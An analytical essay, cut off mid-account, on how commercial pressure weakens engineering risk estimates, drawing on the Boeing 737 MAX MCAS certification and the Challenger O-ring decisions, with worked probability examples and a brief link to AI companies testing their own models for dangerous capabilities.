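# How commercial priorities weaken engineering risk judgment, and what this means for testing dangerous AI capabilities

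## The claim, and how engineers judge risk

Engineering risk analysis means working out what can go wrong with a machine or process, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. Airlines, space agencies, oil companies and armed forces use it to decide whether to fly, launch or start up. The analysts usually work for the organisation that wants to go ahead, or for a contractor it pays. Official investigators of several well-known disasters found that managers had shifted the organisation's rewards towards cost, schedule or sales, and that the technical work had suffered before anyone made the fatal decision.

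The claim is that an organisation in a hurry can become worse at estimating danger, as well as more willing to accept it. Engineers may rate a hazard as less severe than it is, or leave a dangerous condition out of the tests, so even a manager who wants to know the risk gets an estimate that is too low.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, came close to stating this outright. It found "a shift in culture and priorities" at the Ministry of Defence towards business and financial targets, at the expense of safety and airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly). It reported that the ministry's logistics organisation had focused mainly on a programme of change that included cutting output costs by 20% within five years.

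Commercial reorientation is a lasting shift in what an organisation rewards, from technical soundness towards cost, schedule, sales or share price. Executives can cause it through a merger that brings in leaders who measure success differently. They can set a savings target that makes every department look for cuts, including the departments that exist to find faults. They can also use a reorganisation to abolish engineering posts or place them under the managers of the projects they are supposed to question. Staff then learn the new priorities from pay and promotions. These changes do not necessarily damage risk analysis, and evidence is needed to show whether they do.

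The definition includes public bodies that run on business targets. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA sold the space shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites. She wrote that reduced funding had turned NASA from a research agency into one that "operated like a business", with production cycles and worries about efficiency.

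Six cases supply most of the evidence:

- Challenger, January 1986: the space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.
- Columbia, February 2003: another shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven crew members died.
- BP's Texas City refinery, March 2005: an explosion killed 15 workers.
- Nimrod XV230, September 2006: the patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.
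- Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019: two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.
- Starliner, June 2024: faults in the propulsion system of Boeing's new spacecraft stretched a crewed test flight of 8 to 14 days to 93, and nobody was hurt.

AI developers face a related problem. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something seriously harmful, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Often the company that wants to release the model runs the test. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the conditions behind the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters already exist at AI companies. They concede that their evidence also fits a kinder reading, in which the companies are learning under difficult conditions.

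### From hazard to decision

The details differ by industry, but engineers judge risk in roughly the following order. They list the ways a system can fail and grade each failure by its consequences, a step called hazard classification. They estimate how often each failure will happen, using records of similar parts and assumptions about how operators will react. They run tests to check those estimates and assumptions. They put the results into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They revise the safety case as the system ages or its use changes. Someone outside the project checks the work, and then a manager or a regulator decides whether to accept the risk.

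The final decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof. When evidence is thin, the project stops if the people who want to proceed must show that the system is safe, but goes ahead if the people who object must show that it is unsafe.

Mistakes made early in this sequence affect the later steps. Testers who work from a list of hazards will not look for one missing from the list, and an outside reviewer who sees only the finished safety case may never learn what the engineers left out.

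Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules for the early steps. In guidance to manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator ties each grade of severity to a maximum average probability per hour of flight:

| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Order of magnitude, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
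| Major | Much smaller safety margins or heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied upon, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure starts from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. The calculation assumes a round number of 100 failure conditions that could kill people on a large aircraft, so each is allowed a hundredth of the overall rate: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

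No manufacturer can confirm such a rate by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts, and the result is only as reliable as their assumptions. The FAA therefore generally considers a calculation alone insufficient for catastrophic failures, and asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data and methods. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions.

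If engineers grade a catastrophic failure as only hazardous, they are allowed to accept it a hundred times as often, and the ban on single points of failure no longer applies. They will probably also study it less closely, because the FAA expects more extensive analysis of failures with more severe effects. The aircraft can then be far more dangerous than its paperwork indicates, even if every later calculation is correct.

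### A moved threshold and a weaker test

Commercial pressure can do damage in two ways, which call for different remedies. It can lead managers to accept more risk, or it can make them less able to tell how much risk there is.

Take a company that could delay a launch to repair a suspected fault. Let p be the probability of an accident if it goes ahead, L the loss from an accident and D the cost of the delay. If the repair would remove the danger, a company that wants the lowest expected cost proceeds when

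p × L < D

or, put differently, when p is below D/L. That ratio is its decision threshold, the level of estimated risk above which it stops.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cost $10 billion, the delay would cost $3 million, and the probability of an accident, p, is 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company should wait. But if victims, insurers and taxpayers would bear 60% of the loss, the company counts only $4 billion. Its expected loss falls to $2 million, and it launches. The threshold probability above which it would wait has risen from 3 in 10,000 to 7.5 in 10,000. A competing product can also raise the threshold by making delay more expensive, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date faces a similar trade-off personally.

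The engineers in this example estimated p correctly. Lawmakers can correct the decision by making the company pay for more of the harm through liability or fines.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well an analysis separates safe systems from unsafe ones, wherever managers set the threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 designs, 50 are unsafe, and reviewers wrongly stop 10% of the 950 safe ones, so 855 safe designs pass. If the reviewers catch 90% of the unsafe designs, 5 unsafe designs also pass, making up about 0.6% of all that pass. If they catch only 60%, 20 unsafe designs pass and the share rises to about 2.3%.

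The share of approved designs that are unsafe has roughly quadrupled, and an executive might not notice. The better reviewers stopped 140 designs and the worse ones stopped 125, so the review looks almost as strict. The company hasn't gained any speed on its safe products either, because the reviewers still wrongly stop 95 of them. Their warnings have also become less reliable, since 24% of the designs they stop are unsafe, down from about 32%. Managers who complain about false alarms now have a better case than before, and may use it to weaken the review further.

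Liability does much less to prevent harm when engineers underestimate the risk. If the engineers in the launch example had estimated p at 1 in 100,000, the company would have expected a loss of $100,000 and gone ahead even if it were liable for all the harm. Liability gives the company a reason to buy better analysis only if its managers suspect that their current analysis is poor.

Real inquiries often find both kinds of damage together. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA's Starliner investigation criticised leaders who were "overly risk-tolerant", which is a problem with their risk threshold. The investigators also found gaps in qualification, the testing that shows whether hardware meets its requirements (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). Those gaps limited what anyone could have known about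 the spacecraft, however cautious its managers were.

### Why organisations get it wrong

The most familiar explanation is deliberate calculation. Vaughan takes the phrase "amoral calculators" from Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who used it in 1984 for the view that managers break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Kagan and Scholz also attributed some violations to incompetence. Calculation does happen. For example, executives in the American electrical equipment industry admitted that they had known their price fixing was illegal. Ford, in company documents about the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, compared the cost of a redesign with a money value for the lives it would save.

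The view that misconduct generally results from managers' calculations had little support when Vaughan reviewed the research. Peter Grabosky had studied 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Vaughan thought surveys of managers were flawed by design because researchers told respondents that the conduct was illegal and what consequences they might face, which employees seldom know so clearly at work. If calculation is the cause, though, managers may judge the risk correctly and go ahead anyway.

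The Challenger commission's report led Vaughan to expect "amoral, calculating managers" at NASA, as she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She concluded instead that engineers and managers had followed the rules while coming to treat recurring damage as acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly because nothing bad has yet followed from it. Production pressure still matters in her account, but it worked at a "prerational level", shaping what both engineers and managers thought reasonable before they weighed anything. The risk estimate is then wrong, and the people who sign it believe it. Threatening them with punishment is unlikely to help, since they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

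Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, considered the system as a whole. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, unbearable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes people away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from unbearable workload. Both pressures push them towards the limit of safe performance. As people try small variations in how they work, the whole organisation moves towards that limit over time.

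Backup protections make movement towards the edge of safe operation harder to see. When a system has several layers of defence, a breach of one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. Whether one department's shortcut is safe depends on what other departments have done to the remaining layers, and Rasmussen argued that these layers tend to decay under constant cost pressure. His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where the people responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and timetables had each made savings in their own area without seeing the combined effect. Safety campaigns counter this pressure only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the edge lies and let them practise working near it.

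Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* calls this movement drift into failure and traces it through the maintenance of one aircraft part. In 2000 Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after the screw mechanism that moved its horizontal tail failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985 and 1,000 by 1987, then rose to 1,200, 1,600 and, in 1996, about 2,550. Each extension was a modest step from the one before. Dekker attributes the pattern to uneven feedback. The airline could immediately measure what it saved by greasing less often, but it had no comparable measure of the safety it gave up. Every uneventful flight looked like proof that the new interval was fine. Technicians measured wear in the thread, but nobody required them to keep track of the figures.

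The original engineers may have judged the risk correctly in a case like this. Their estimate was for an aircraft greased every 300 hours, and by 1996 mechanics were no longer greasing it that often.

Drift is easy to recognise after an accident. This makes the idea appealing but also weakens it, because investigators rarely reconstruct the history of an airline that stretched its maintenance intervals and never had a crash. Barkett and colleagues accept the same limit for their own disaster cases, which can show how such a process works but not how often it ends badly.

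Still, the three accounts ought to leave different traces in an organisation's files. If a manager calculated that the risk was worth taking, the files should contain a realistic estimate that the manager overruled. If the risk was normalised, they should contain a series of sincere approvals, each citing the last uneventful result as evidence. If practice drifted, they should contain an old analysis that nobody reopened as the work changed. Investigators of a single disaster can find all three traces in different departments.

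## Hazard assumptions fitted to a sales promise: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997, and Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. In 2004, Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the company's culture, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that it was still a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

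The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it, using some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The report is strongest where it quotes Boeing's emails and minutes. Its account of the merger's effects relies mostly on press reports and on current and former employees who contacted the committee.

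Boeing did not want to build the MAX at first. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines meant to cut fuel use by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the re-engined 737 as the MAX.

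One industry analyst estimated that developing the 737 MAX would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new design. Boeing could probably have afforded the difference. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks from 2013 to 2019. But a new aircraft would have taken longer, and executives feared losing orders to Airbus in the meantime.

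### The training promise

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX with little retraining. The FAA grades this training from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level A by reading a bulletin, and Level B by taking a lecture or computer course followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing set out to keep the MAX at Level B or below. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that this was a "design objective".

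In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later held 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total discount could have reached nearly $400 million. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken around 7% or 8% of its profit on each Southwest aircraft. A simulator requirement would also have removed a selling point against Airbus, which might have cost Boeing more than the discount.

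In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA was still questioning that assumption and did not provisionally agree until August 2016. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked at least one airline out of simulator training and boasted to a colleague in 2017 that he saved the company a "sick amount" of money.

### How Boeing graded an MCAS failure

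The MAX's engines were too large to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one certification test, pilots tighten a turn at high speed, and the resistance they feel in the control column has to change smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

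The first version could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, a combination that airline passengers hardly ever experience. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have triggered it by itself.

Engineers had to decide how bad it would be if MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't. For normal flight they graded this failure as major, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American government's accident investigators. Under the FAA's scheme a major failure may happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. The grade depended on three beliefs about pilots:

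- They would notice the problem, because a wheel beside them would turn, the nose would drop or the control column would feel heavier.
- They could return to level flight with the control column or the electric switches that adjust the stabiliser.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had memorised for it, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

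The major grade also meant that MCAS could rely on a single sensor, because the FAA's ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic failures. Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. Angle-of-attack sensors were not especially dependable. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which jetways, birds or ground equipment had damaged them on American aircraft.

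Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, an air force refuelling tanker. The House committee reported that this version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The tanker's pilots could also override it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing tested its assumptions about how pilots would react in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched the pilots' responses, but they did not simulate the broken sensor that might set MCAS off. The NTSB pointed out that in a real aircraft, the same false reading would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. An airline crew would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots faced.

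Even in the simpler test, in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's later requirements documents gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds, the figure used in federal guidance, but noted that a pilot who took longer than ten seconds could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of the document between 2015 and 2018. It told the House committee that it had no record of giving any of them to the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

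A typical reaction time is a poor basis for a severity grade when slow reactions are fatal. Suppose that MCAS misfires once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a failure graded major, and that one crew in 100 reacts too slowly. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could react too slowly, and a handful of simulator sessions could not have established that.

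Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions on all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In a 2002 study, the FAA and the industry had warned that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that the FAA make Boeing and other airliner manufacturers consider how every alert that accompanies a failure might affect pilots. It also called for validated methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which problem to deal with first.

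### A stronger MCAS and an old analysis

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit. In the version Boeing delivered, a high reading from one angle sensor was enough to trigger MCAS whenever the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

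Boeing partly re-evaluated the system after this change, so the House committee's statement that Boeing failed to re-evaluate it is too sweeping. The NTSB noted that pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator and that Boeing concluded the hazard grade was still major. But Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated its analysis of what single or combined failures could do. An international panel of regulators also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the change.

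Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the ten-second test. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Some of those engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another engineer thought repeated activation was a safety issue only if a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which later happened in both crashes.

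Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, they reasoned that a false reading would also set off other systems, such as the stall warning, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". In the accidents, those other warnings made the problem harder for the pilots to identify.

The engineers who dismissed the concerns in these exchanges seem to have believed their own answers rather than knowingly accepted the risk.

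### What pilots did not know

About three hours after the redesign meeting began, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later testified that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with details of its systems.

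Every MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

The pilots in both accidents did respond to MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the NTSB reported that the crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end. They never cut power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the control column. The power seems to have been back on when MCAS activated for the last time.

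A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do. Boeing had assumed that an ordinary crew of two would manage this without help. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that the assumptions behind the MAX's certification did not match the experience of real crews, who faced several alarms at once.

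### Which commercial pressure affected which decision

The clearest evidence comes from a meeting in May 2013. An entry in Boeing's tracking database contained a proposal to drop the name MCAS, on the grounds that every new "buzzword" cost the company and its airlines money through changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The team decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also adjusted the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

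Boeing disputes the House committee's reading of this, and told the committee in 2020 that Boeing staff had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from the FAA. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented it as a modification of the speed trim system, and that FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail.

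In 2013 an engineer proposed another safety feature, synthetic airspeed, which would compute a speed for the aircraft to compare with its sensors' readings. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have jeopardised the training goal.

For other decisions the link is weaker:

| Decision | Likely commercial pressure | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Describing MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim | Training promise, cost of certification and manuals | Documented in Boeing's 2013 records |
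| Refusing synthetic airspeed | Training promise, cost | Documented, according to the House committee |
| Removing MCAS from the manual | Training promise | Inferred; Boeing says pilots did not need the detail |
| Not repeating the failure analysis in 2016 | Schedule | Inferred from the timing, a year before certification |
| Relying on one sensor | Cost, training promise | Inferred; the major grade allowed it |
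| Assuming that pilots would react quickly | Training promise | Weak; Boeing made the same assumption on all its models |

The training promise gave Boeing reasons not to question its mistaken belief about pilots, though it probably did not create that belief. If the company had treated the ten-second result as a serious problem, it might have had to teach pilots about MCAS in a simulator, which it had promised to avoid. Describing MCAS as a small addition also made the FAA less likely to find the mistake.

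### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle a false angle-of-attack reading, in a notice that did not mention MCAS. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated the danger using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The estimate depended on how much the fleet would fly, how often the fault would occur, how often crews would fail to recover and how many people would be on board. According to the House committee, the staff found that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

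A rough calculation shows how this compares with the FAA's own limits. Suppose the fleet grew to 3,600 aircraft, about as many as Boeing had sold when the FAA certified the MAX, and that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The crash rate would be

15 ÷ (3,600 × 3,000 × 30) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

or about one crash in 22 million hours. That is 46 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

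Regulators often let an aircraft fly while its manufacturer prepares a fix, because the risk over a few months is much smaller than over the aircraft's lifetime. On the same assumptions, the fleet would suffer one crash every 7,200 aircraft-years. If about 300 aircraft were in service that winter, they would have flown about 75 aircraft-years in the three months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the chance of a second crash in that time would have been about 1 in 100. FAA staff probably underestimated how often sensors would fail or crews would lose control, though the agency may have been unlucky.

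The FAA's decision also raises the question of how much risk it would accept. Its staff had forecast far more crashes than its rules allow, yet the agency maintained that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. The forecast may not have influenced senior officials much. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

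### Does the merger explain the crashes?

In the popular version of this history, managers from McDonnell Douglas ruined Boeing's engineering with their preoccupation with profit. A South China Morning Post review of Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind* describes a great engineering company hollowed out by self-interested senior managers. In *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, Andrew Hopkins (2025), a sociologist who advised the American investigation of the Texas City explosion, also traces the crashes to a shift in the late 20th century towards shareholder returns. He argues that the pursuit of profit led Boeing to neglect human factors, the study of how people use machines, and that nobody at the company had a complete view of the resulting design failures.

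A direct link to the merger is doubtful. Boeing launched the MAX 14 years after the merger, and the immediate cause was Airbus's new aircraft, which would have put pressure on any competitor. Since 1988, nine years before the merger, FAA guidance had also allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly.

Engineers led Boeing both before and after the MAX's launch, so accountants did not simply replace them at the top. Phil Condit, who led the company through the merger and the move to Chicago, was an engineer, as was Muilenburg, who was in charge when the FAA certified the MAX. Jim McNerney, the chief executive who launched the plane, was not an engineer.

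This objection is weaker if rewards matter more than executives' backgrounds. Hopkins argues in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (2025) that an organisation's culture depends on its structure, including who reports to whom and what leaders measure and reward. For example, staff who check quality should answer to a senior quality manager rather than to the head of the local business. On this view, an engineer who runs a company on cost targets will get much the same results as an accountant.

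Adam Dickson, an engineer who left Boeing in 2018 after 30 years, told Catchpole (2019), in *Boeing's CEO Says Its Culture Will Fix Its Problems*, that senior managers set specific cost-reduction targets and that the pressure reached individual engineers. He said teams that knew they had a serious problem kept quiet, hoping another team would have to admit to a delay first. Although Dickson had worked at Boeing since before the 1997 merger, he dated the cost targets to the end of his career. His is only one account, but it suggests that the change in rewards reached some engineers long after the merger.

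Boeing's previous new airliner, the 787, suggests a problem larger than MCAS. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions there too. This is evidence against the view of Muilenburg, who rejected the idea of a wider cultural problem and told Congress that the company had made specific mistakes. But both programmes came after the merger, so blaming the merger itself would also require evidence that Boeing analysed comparable hazards more carefully before 1997.

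## Past success taken as proof of safety: Challenger

NASA had paying customers and a launch schedule in the 1980s, though it had no shareholders. It had always advertised the space shuttle as a way to make spaceflight "routine and economical", according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Flying more often would make each flight cheaper. An early plan called for one flight a week, and in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which strained its staff and equipment, and scheduled 15 for 1986.

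In July 1982, after only four test flights, President Reagan announced that the programme's first priority was to make the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective". NASA began to manage the shuttle as a finished product. In 1983 it stopped requiring its project offices to report most flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. The safety official who proposed this later said that the old requirements were not productive in the operational phase. NASA also put off buying spare parts, so technicians preparing Challenger for its last flight took 45 parts from other shuttles. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more.

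The commission concluded that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". A recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* refers more bluntly to "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". However, the commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch on 28 January 1986.

### How burned seals became acceptable

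Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was meant to hold back the burning gas, and the second was a backup. A layer of putty was supposed to keep the heat away from both, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

Cost weighed heavily in NASA's choice of Thiokol. The agency's selection board ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development, but officials decided that the technical criticisms were easy to fix and that no other bidder could match its price. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two more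 memos for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to them.

The Rogers Commission traced what happened once the shuttle began to fly:

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | NASA left the damage out of its top-level review of the next flight |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the backup ring might fail to seal once the joint had opened | NASA listed the joint as a single point of failure, then waived its own rule requiring a backup |
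| February 1984 | Gas damaged two joints on the tenth flight | Marshall recorded that no remedy was required |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), soot got past the primary rings | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| June 1985 | Inspectors found a primary ring, in a joint at a booster's nozzle, that had never sealed | Marshall barred further launches until someone dealt with the problem, then waived the bar for six flights in a row |
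| December 1985 | The problem was still unsolved | Thiokol asked to close the file; one of its engineers testified that Marshall had requested this |

Managers defended these decisions with numbers. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The ring that failed on the April 1985 flight had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Marshall attributed this to a bad seal that a leak test had missed because its pressure was too low, so it raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints.

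Yet the stronger leak test was probably damaging the seals. Marshall had already introduced it on the joints between segments, where it blew holes in the putty that gave hot gas a path to the rings. Those joints had been damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but were damaged on more than half of the flights after the change. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission he had known the test could cause such holes. He preferred it because it showed that the primary ring could seal.

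The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the reasoning behind the margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. He compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers intended no crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor left. Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion was also a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

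NASA's method of tracking faults made the problem worse. Reviewers focused on anomalies unlike those on earlier flights, so once an O-ring had burned and the crew had returned safely, a similar burn on the next flight got less attention.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily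 very close to 1.0".

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of losing it is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest p that this record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set that expression to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record could therefore rule out only loss rates above about 12%, or one flight in nine. A shuttle with a true risk of 1 in 100 would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time, and one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would almost always do so, so 24 safe flights could not show which estimate was right. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate the managers' figure by flying alone, which would take about 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

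The flights with burned rings were even less reassuring. Seven of the 24 had damage in the joints between segments, and all seven landed safely. The same calculation for seven flights gives an upper limit of about 35%, so NASA could not rule out that a damaged joint would destroy the shuttle one time in three. The damage was also much better evidence about the joint's design than the safe landings were, but the managers had counted the landings as successes and given the damage little weight.

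### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and at 8:45 that evening they joined a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. He later compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol had squeezed O-ring material between two plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, Thiokol expected the backup ring to seal reliably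 only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

According to Rogers Commission testimony, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy thought the backup ring would hold. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. He said a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

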